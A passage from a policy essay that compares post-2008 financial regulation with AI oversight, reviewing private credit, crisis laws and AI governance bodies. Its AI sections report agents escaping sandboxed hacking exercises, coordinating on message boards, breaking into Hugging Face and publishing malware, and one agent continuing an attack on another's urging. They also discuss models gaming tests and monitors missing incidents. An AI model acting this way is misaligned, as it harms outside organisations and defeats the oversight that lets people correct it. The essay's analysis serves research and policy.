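Much of the growth since then has been in private credit, where investment funds lend directly to companies. The International Monetary Fund put the market at about $2.1 trillion in 2023, including money that investors had promised but the funds had not yet lent.

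Banks are still involved because they lend to the funds. Suppose a bank needs capital worth 10% of its risk-weighted assets. If it lends $100 to a company at a weight of 100%, it needs $10 of capital. Now suppose a fund makes the loan instead, with $35 from its investors and $65 borrowed from the bank. The fund's investors take the first losses, so American rules can weight the bank's loan at as little as 20%. At that weight, the bank needs $1.30 of capital.

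This may make the system safer. The $35 from investors can absorb much larger losses than the bank's $10, and many funds are less vulnerable to runs because they don't let investors withdraw on demand. But bank supervisors now see a loan to a fund and have to find out separately what the fund owns, who else has lent to it and how much its investors can withdraw. American banks had lent more than $1 trillion to nonbank financial firms by 2025. The Financial Stability Board says the shift to nonbanks could either stabilise or destabilise the financial system, but its evaluation did not investigate which was happening.

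### The rescues of March 2020

The pandemic was the first severe test of the new rules. Banks kept lending, and both international bodies regard this as a success. But enormous government support for households, companies and markets spared banks many losses. The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards* acknowledges that the effects of its reforms are difficult to separate from the effects of that support.

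The worst of the panic was outside the banks. In two weeks, large investors withdrew about 30% of the money in the money market funds that served them and made short-term loans to banks and companies. Funds of this kind had needed a rescue in 2008, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had adopted new rules for them in 2014. One rule let a fund charge for withdrawals or suspend them if its most liquid assets fell below 30% of the total. Investors who saw a fund approaching that level had a reason to leave first, so the rule probably encouraged the kind of run it was meant to stop. In 2023 the commission removed the link between that threshold and withdrawal fees or suspensions.

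Hedge funds and foreign investors were also selling US government bonds faster than dealers could buy them. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of these bonds in about four weeks. It also arranged loans to support money market funds, for the second time in 12 years. It announced that it would buy corporate bonds, which it had never done before.

The pandemic rescues are weaker evidence of failure than those of 2008, because nobody in finance caused the pandemic and letting markets collapse would have hurt people who had taken no financial risks. But they show that the reforms had mostly moved the need for public support from banks to markets, rather than removing it. The rescues also gave investors in those markets more reason to expect help the next time.

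### Larger versions of the old rules

Kress and Zhang help to explain these mixed results. They argue that most of the new rules are larger versions of older rules for single banks, and that such rules tend to miss the connections between firms and other weaknesses of the system as a whole. Stress tests, for example, estimate each bank's losses but leave out how one bank's response affects the others. If a bank loses $1 and sells $28 of assets, the test counts the $1 but not the resulting fall in prices for everyone else.

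Kress and Zhang put the G-SIB surcharge, the countercyclical buffer and the mortgage rules in an intermediate group that comes close to protecting the whole system. They blame officials as well as the rules, because officials often had tools that could have served the wider system but chose to use them narrowly. For example, American regulators left the countercyclical buffer at zero before the pandemic.

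Their example of neglected connections between firms is Archegos, a company that invested one man's fortune. It had made huge bets on a few companies' shares with money from several large banks, and none of the banks knew how much the others had provided. When the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay, and the banks lost more than $10 billion, about half of it at Credit Suisse. Each bank had records of its own deals, as AIG's customers had before 2008, but nobody had added them up in time.

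Rules for single banks and rules for the whole system overlap more than the argument suggests. A bank with twice the capital sells half as many assets after the same loss, so rules for single banks also protect the system. Kress and Zhang agree that the reforms "undoubtedly improved" on what came before. Their criticism is most convincing for nonbanks and for risks that several firms share. In those cases, requiring each bank to hold more capital can limit the damage but does little to reveal the danger.

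### Should crisis laws expire?

Roberta Romano proposes that crisis laws should expire unless Congress renews them, reasoning that legislators might have written better rules if they had waited to learn more. In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), she argues that hurried legislators adopt ready-made proposals, whether or not those address the cause of the crisis. The American political system then makes the resulting laws hard to change.

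Dodd-Frank fits this description in at least one respect, because Congress passed it six months before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported on the causes of the crisis. Romano had made a similar criticism of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed within weeks of the collapse of the telephone company WorldCom. She found that existing research gave little support to several of the act's main requirements for how companies should be run.

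A renewal vote would make legislators look at the evidence once more of it existed. Romano would also give regulators more freedom to grant exemptions and test alternatives, since even a well-informed law can become outdated.

Her opponents, including John Coffee, reply that the industry's resistance is a problem as well as ignorance. If only a crisis can overcome that resistance, Congress may have to choose between passing a flawed law during the crisis and passing none.

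An expiry date also means that a rule's supporters, rather than its opponents, have to win the next vote. Normally, an industry that wants to remove a rule needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. If the rule is due to expire, its supporters need all of those to keep it.

Congress authorised the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, only temporarily and has had to renew that authorisation periodically. In 2000, during a long boom, the renewal became part of a law that left most privately negotiated derivatives largely unregulated, including credit default swaps like AIG's. Senior financial officials had recommended much of this, so the law was not simply a favour to the industry, but they got it badly wrong even though they had time to study the question.

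Crisis laws are also easier to change than Romano suggests, at least when large firms want them changed. In December 2014 Congress used a spending bill to remove most of a Dodd-Frank rule that would have made banks move certain derivatives out of their insured subsidiaries. The 2018 act followed less than four years later. Mistakes in crisis laws are most likely to last when no powerful group has a reason to fight them.

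Romano argues persuasively that legislators know little in a crisis, but her opponents have the better argument about whether the resulting laws should expire automatically. A compulsory review that leaves the law in force unless Congress votes to change it would provide much of the learning she wants. Congress could ignore the review, but the public would not lose a rule just because legislators failed to act.

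Ready-made proposals are also less of a weakness than Romano implies, because they can be developed before Congress has to act in a hurry. The Treasury had proposed closing the Office of Thrift Supervision in March 2008, before Lehman failed. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed an agency to protect buyers of financial products in 2007. Both ideas became part of Dodd-Frank.

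## Could AI risks build up unseen until a sudden failure?

Anyone drafting AI rules before a crisis has to judge where a failure might come from. Researchers have described several ways danger could build up unseen. Some of that danger became visible in the summer of 2026, when AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions on a computer, reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed off and broke into other organisations' systems.

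### Models that only their developers use

Developers use new models for research and testing before releasing them, and they never release some models. Outsiders cannot examine unreleased models or learn from their mistakes.

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI had never meant to release. Most of its agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from each other. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, and by 26 May an agent had reached the internet.

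An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. But when the agents' activity crashed the software store in early July, the managers who responded did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant. They fixed the flaws they had found and restarted a set of hacking exercises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents soon built a new message board, which about 1,200 of them used over the following week. They were looking for ways to pass the exercises, and 93% of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Some agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers.

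OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first note and three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Most of this risk went unseen because no one had put the information together, not because anyone had hidden it. Before 2008 some financial firms could not add up their own housing exposure across divisions, and at OpenAI the relevant facts were likewise spread across different teams. Monitoring the models' written reasoning might also have helped. OpenAI was already doing this in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these exercises. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is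 encouraging, but an incident that staff have already studied is easier to catch than a new one.

### Tests that gave no warning

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one case, Claude published malicious software in a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

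Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. Its pre-release audits had not indicated anything this severe.

Tests may also understate what models can do, because some models behave differently when they detect a test. Evaluators therefore give some weight to what happens after public release, but this evidence doesn't exist for models used only inside a company. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major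 incident.

Neither METR nor Anthropic knew that an early version of the same model had broken into third parties' systems during an exercise in January. Anthropic did not find the incident until August. Knowing about it might not have changed METR's conclusion, which concerned catastrophes, but an independent reviewer was assessing the model's record with a relevant part missing.

### Weaknesses that many systems share

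The senior claims on pools of mortgages were safe only if the loans did not default together. A user who relies on several AI models for safety similarly assumes that the models will not make mistakes together.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of exam answers. In one, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In the other collection, which covered 349 models and mostly offered more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

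Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A firm that adds a second leading model as a check may therefore get less protection than it expects, and the protection could shrink as models improve.

These figures probably overstate how much the models' flaws overlap. Exam questions often include one tempting wrong answer, which people choose too. Some official answers are also wrong, so two models that both answered correctly would count as sharing an error. This would happen most often with good models.

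Even so, shared errors can make it harder to catch mistakes by comparing models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Kim and colleagues also found that when one model grades another, it tends to accept the mistakes it would have made itself.

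Developers use models to monitor other models, so they face a version of this problem. Anthropic tested new monitors on its past incidents. One type would have missed the malicious Python software case because the agent's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated.

Weaknesses might also spread through training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on those numbers alone, it often came to favour the same animal. Developers commonly train models on other models' output, so a harmful trait could in principle spread without anyone being able to see it in the data.

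The effect seems fragile, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on small, freely available models. The trait transferred when they trained a small add-on to the student, but not when they retrained the whole model. Transfer also depended on the student's opening instructions. One student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in only about 13% when given no instructions. Nief and colleagues could not test the OpenAI models in which the original effect was reliable, because OpenAI does not publish how it trains them for customers. Subliminal learning is much weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than the matching errors are.

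A simpler shared weakness contributed to the 2026 incidents. Anthropic eventually found four cases involving four different models, all in exercises built by the same outside company. That was a common shock, whereas OpenAI's incident looked more like contagion. One OpenAI agent paused because attacking a real company seemed unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

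### Small harms that add up

Some dangers may produce no incident until late. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses the term accumulative risk for AI harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that each weaken society a little until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI took over more of these roles, institutions would need people less, and people could lose influence over them even if no AI system attacked anyone.

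Mortgage risk built up similarly, through loans that each looked tolerable. Hacker and colleagues call the result a collective harm when the damage to society exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals.

Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market is a small example of how AI risks could build up unseen. Each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the 20th power) would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. No firm would notice anything wrong, since each would still interview a quarter of its applicants. But human recruiters also agree about weak applications, and the simulation did not include them for comparison, so the models may have caused only part of the gap.

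There is little evidence that AI risks are building up on a larger scale. *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (2026) presents job losses as a greater danger than an AI-driven financial crisis. It mentions several hundred human resources jobs that AI replaced at IBM and a forecast that 39% of workers' core skills will be disrupted by 2030. Both are weak evidence about whether people are losing control of their institutions. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about incentives is plausible, but it does not identify when a gradual loss of influence would become hard to reverse.

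### The case that AI risk is visible

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to notice and correct problems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a capability and putting it to use. A company that wants to use AI for important work has to find a reliable product, reorganise its staff and satisfy its regulators and insurers. Electricity took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign the factories around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, most failures will happen while few people depend on the failed system, and everyone else can learn from those failures.

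The 2026 incidents give this view considerable support. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking exercises that day and published its findings a week later. OpenAI paused some of its training, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. It also started requiring monitoring whenever its most capable models use software tools in training or tests. These responses were very fast compared with the years regulators took to respond to the 2008 run on money market funds.

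Developers also have better records than bank supervisors did, because they keep transcripts of their agents' actions and written reasoning. Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. Economists could not study bilateral repo this way because nobody had collected the records.

The models in these incidents were also running without the safeguards that protect ordinary users. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure in such exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the standard ChatGPT instructions and software. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Python case, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. None of the incidents came close to being systemic. They harmed a handful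 of organisations and had no noticeable effect on the wider economy.

### Did the warnings work?

The companies responded well once they knew about the incidents, but they found out through a long chain of events. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion, OpenAI traced it to its own models, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look. By then, Anthropic's January incident had gone unnoticed for about six months. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report, the two it could reach had not noticed the attacks either. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might still have found the agents through its own alert, but Anthropic would have had less reason to search when it did.

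More searching also turned up more incidents, at least at first. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that OpenAI disclosed two more cases in early August. At about the same time, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that an agent had invented identities to plant malicious software during the institute's own exercises. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given this agent internet access on purpose, so closing the connection would not have been the remedy.

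Anthropic's widest search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is the best evidence that the company has now found most incidents of this type in its records, but four cases are too few to measure how reliable the search was. A search that catches only 70% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24%). Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, which would have made them easier to find.

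The known incidents are not a random sample, because people are more likely to notice agents that crash a server or attack a company with a good security team. Anthropic found no sign that its agents had tried to hide what they did. Agents that did try would be harder to find, just as Lehman's Repo 105 deals were harder to find than its property holdings.

Developers also strongly influence what outsiders learn. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a research group that studies how to control AI systems, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the investigators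 to look only at 7 to 13 July. That left out the warning signs in May and the days after 13 July, when agents took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI described both periods in its own account, but outsiders had less opportunity to check what happened in them. Anthropic has since given METR a broader investigation, initially of eight weeks.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against a model that its developer has not released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers, and no company had needed to reorganise itself around them. Some products also spread much faster than electricity did. Re-pooled mortgage securities became common within a few years, partly because investors could buy them by relying on a credit rating, without changing their own way of working. AI agents that fit into a company's existing software might spread as easily.

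The 2026 incidents are therefore good evidence that developers will act on a dramatic failure, at least when its victims are outside the company and the damage is small, but they give little reason to think anyone would notice a quieter one in time. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too gloomy, since several more disclosures followed within weeks of the first. But OpenAI did not act on what its staff saw in May, which makes the case for relying on such warnings much weaker.

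### AI as a cause of ordinary financial crises

AI could also contribute to a familiar kind of financial crisis, even if no AI system ever escaped from a test. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that firms using the same few models may react to news in the same way and sell the same assets at once. Trading desks that followed the same value-at-risk rules created this danger before 2008, and AI could make the selling faster and harder to stop. Models that learn from past data also tend to predict rare events poorly, so many firms could underestimate the same danger.

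This is still mainly a worry about the future. Cecchetti and colleagues report that banks most often use AI for tasks such as customer support and fraud detection, while fund managers mainly use it to support human decisions.

If many firms used the same AI model, a single flaw could make all their agents fail at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each use an AI agent, and each agent independently has a serious fault on 1% of days. About ten agents fail on a typical day, and there is almost no chance that even 50 fail together. Now suppose all the agents run on one model, which has a flaw that disables every agent on one day in a thousand. All 1,000 then fail together about once every three years, and adding more firms would not reduce that risk.

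Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing for themselves, prove a general version of this result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk and that firms would have to depend less on any one model. Their conclusion about monitoring depends on the assumption that reviewers cannot stop an irreversible action in time, which will be true of some actions but not others. Their figures are illustrative, so they do not show how large the risk is today.

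The other possible cause is the borrowing that pays for data centres. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker's sales rise and the developer gains computing power, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

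Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than double the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank estimates these companies' total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. That total includes debt, leases, promises to buy equipment, guarantees and backup credit, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

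The guarantees and backup credit resemble the promises banks made to their conduits. But the $4 trillion is not an estimate of losses, and the cloud companies are very profitable and, unlike Bear Stearns, do not depend on overnight loans. A fall in the value of AI companies would not necessarily cause a banking crisis. Technology shares lost trillions of dollars after 2000 without causing one in the United States, largely because banks and other heavily indebted investors did not own many of them. The danger now depends on who holds the bonds and private loans, and how much those investors have borrowed.

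The Bank reports that spillovers between markets have been limited so far and the British financial system has been resilient. It also treats the summer's agent incidents as a reason to worry more about cyberattacks and about financial firms' reliance on the same technology providers. Mendonca and Baily consider the financial risk manageable if regulators act promptly. Regulators have at least started out knowing more about the borrowing than they knew about banks' conduits in 2006.

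## Who watches for AI risk across the whole industry today?

The Bank of England can assess AI companies' borrowing because Parliament made it responsible for the stability of the whole financial system. No public body has the same responsibility for AI. Several bodies watch part of the industry, with very different powers:

| Arrangement | What it examines | Can it compel information? | Can it act? |
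|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Mostly one model at a time | Yes | Yes, with fines and limits on sales in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | One developer at a time, with a yearly summary of incidents from 2027 | Only the reports the law lists | Fines for breaking the law's own rules |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | One developer at a time, with a yearly report | Only what the law lists | Fines |
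| US framework for access before release | One model at a time | No | Only through other laws, such as export controls |
| British and American AI institutes | Mostly one model at a time, with some study of trends | No | No |
| METR's work at Anthropic | One company | No | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The whole field, mostly from published evidence | No | No |

### What "systemic risk" means in EU law

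The EU has the strongest powers, but its AI Act uses "systemic risk" in an unusual sense. In Article 55, the term covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely among the businesses and people who use the technology.

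If a thousand hospitals relied on the same small, cheap model and it failed in all of them on the same day, the harm would be systemic in the financial sense. But the model would probably fall outside the Act's class because it is not among the most advanced. Hacker and colleagues list other dangers that the definition handles badly, including models from different companies failing at the same time.

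The European Commission has some room to correct this. It can add a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations to the class, based on criteria that include the number of users and access to tools, and it can change the threshold itself. Hacker and colleagues doubt that these powers are enough, because the criteria are still tied to the idea of the most advanced models.

Developers must notify the Commission when they are developing a model in this class. Article 55 then gives them four duties:

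- test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack

The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns these duties into procedures. A developer that signs it agrees to assess four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer must send the AI Office a report on each new model and notify it of any serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it complies.

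Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce all this. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. A panel of 60 outside scientists can alert it to dangers, but under the EU AI Act's *Article 90* these alerts are about particular models. The AI Office is the only body that receives reports from most of the leading developers and could compare them, but Article 55 doesn't require it to make that comparison.

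The first test of these powers began in October, when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the agents that had broken out of tests that summer. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

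Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research before putting them on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development, which suggests that some risks before release count. The Commission may find it easier to argue that the Act applies to Anthropic, since one of Anthropic's incidents involved an early version of a model it later sold. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. If the exemption covers such models, the Commission, the strongest AI regulator in the world, has no power over the models that outsiders know least about.

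### What American law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish their safety policies. If they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, they must also regularly send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This gives California some information about unreleased models, although the developers write the summaries themselves.

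Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of the law. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground.

Schwab and colleagues discuss a comparison of SB 53 with the EU rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it reviews, without naming companies. If ten developers each have 30 near misses in a year, that summary could correctly show zero incidents.

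New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it sets up an office to assess the developers and publish yearly reports. The office will not license models, but it will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and has staff who know how to inspect companies.

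The federal government relies mainly on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let officials examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The October 2026 Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* calls the result a licensing system in practice. Officials can therefore act on a single model when they are worried enough, but nobody outside government knows what evidence they use. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework.

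### Institutes that test by invitation

Much of governments' technical expertise in AI is in national AI institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before and after release, with the developers' agreement. Neither can demand access to a model or stop its release. According to Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), neither CAISI nor the export-control bureau has a mandate to make companies report incidents. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that almost every body that evaluates AI lacks the power to act on what it finds.

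Testing models only with companies' consent still has some advantages. An institute that tests several companies' models can notice a weakness they share, and developers may be franker with a body that can't fine them. The British institute has also disclosed that agents in its own tests took unauthorised action against real systems or people in 19 cases across ten evaluation runs. But a company can stop cooperating, and it has the most reason to do so when it has something to hide.

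### What METR saw inside Anthropic

The deepest outside inspection so far was also voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared this to having supervisors work inside banks. METR was already at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI.

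The pace of AI progress matters because safety tests and laws could fall behind if models improve much faster than people expect. It is hard to see from outside, since the fastest progress may be in models that a company has not released.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the findings, they held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay them. By comparison, when METR (2026) assessed one of Anthropic's models before its release that September, it had one interview, a questionnaire and ten working days to test the model.

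METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines many test scores into one measure of capability. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

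METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. When METR included other developers' models, the index had grown at only 1.4 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests. Someone with internal data from every developer could probably find out which explanation is right, but METR had such access only at Anthropic.

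The inspection also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company was less sure and called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied 1.97.

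The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models, so the review may not have changed its mind.

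### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on removed evidence, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

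That is a reasonable motive, and not only a commercial one, since without the redactions a report that warned about fast progress could have contributed to it. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress demand the full version.

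Anthropic also narrowed METR's inspection partway through, dropping a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, but the company being inspected still decided what the inspectors would look at.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot check Anthropic at all, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

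Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in calling the arrangement meaningless. METR's published conclusion was less reassuring than Anthropic's public statement. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a weak staff survey.

### How a bank examiner's position differs

American law requires regulators to examine large banks at least once a year. Examiners can read any of a bank's records and question its officers under oath, and the bank cannot cancel part of the examination. If examiners find an unsafe practice, their agency can order the bank to stop it, and in serious cases can remove the managers responsible.

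Bank examinations are also more secret than METR's work. The examiners' findings belong to the regulator, and a bank may not publish its own rating. The public therefore learned more about Anthropic from METR than it normally learns about a bank from an examination. The secrecy lets examiners see trade secrets without passing them to competitors. A government examiner with similar powers could have read everything Anthropic removed and shown it to other officials.

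Regulators with legal power don't always use it. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners spent months on an agreement they never delivered, while METR published its findings a week after its work at Anthropic ended. An evaluator whose only tool is publicity has a strong reason to publish promptly. But if Anthropic had ignored the findings, METR could only have repeated them publicly.

Examiners also see many banks, which helps them recognise when one is unusual. METR has some of this experience. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments, and it gives technical help to the European AI Office. However, each company took part voluntarily and could refuse next time. Under an agreement that Anthropic calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update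 on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as a pledge, so a company that breaks it may suffer only embarrassment.

### The nearest things to a financial stability report

Twice a year the Bank of England publishes an assessment of the whole financial system, using data that firms must supply. Two publications do part of this job for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* covers the widest range of dangers, but its writers summarise research and cannot require companies to provide records. They can report that developers do not disclose important information, but not what that information is.

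The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, covers fewer subjects but has better evidence. It draws on the institute's own tests of more than 30 models. The testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, though some newer ones took them much longer. Findings like this are useful because they apply across companies. But the tests depend on which models developers let the institute examine, and they cannot show how a company uses its models internally.

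The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can also follow the Bank's report with an order, for example to limit large mortgages, but neither AI publication comes from a body with similar power.

### What nobody measures

No public body has comparable figures on how capable each developer's unreleased models are or how much its research is speeding up. METR's estimate for Anthropic is the best available, and no one has inspected Anthropic's rivals in the same way. Nobody outside the companies can say how they divide their computing power between safety and capabilities, how many AI agents they run internally, or what those agents have permission to do.

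No one keeps a common record of near misses, either. The companies disclosed several incidents in 2026, but each searched its own records using its own methods. If one company reports four incidents and another reports none, the second may be safer or may have looked less carefully.

The largest gap is probably in tracking what companies share. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in exercises from one outside supplier, yet no regulator keeps a list of which developers share suppliers, training data or monitoring models. No one knows how many hospitals, banks or power companies the failure of a particular model would disrupt.

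Financial supervisors have come closest to collecting this kind of information. EU law makes financial firms keep registers of their technology suppliers, and in November 2025 supervisors used those registers to name 19 suppliers as critical to the sector. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses an AI model through one of those cloud companies may rely on the same model as its competitors, and the list would not show this.

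## What would bank-style regulation of AI look like?

Bank supervisors began collecting facts like these across the whole industry only after a crisis. Mehta's 2026 paper is the most detailed plan for doing the same with AI before a crisis happens. It covers only models that developers use internally, since these are often the most capable and the least regulated.

One layer of the plan gets warnings to people who can respond, and the other sets safety requirements that become stricter the more damage a model could do.

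### Getting a warning to someone who can act

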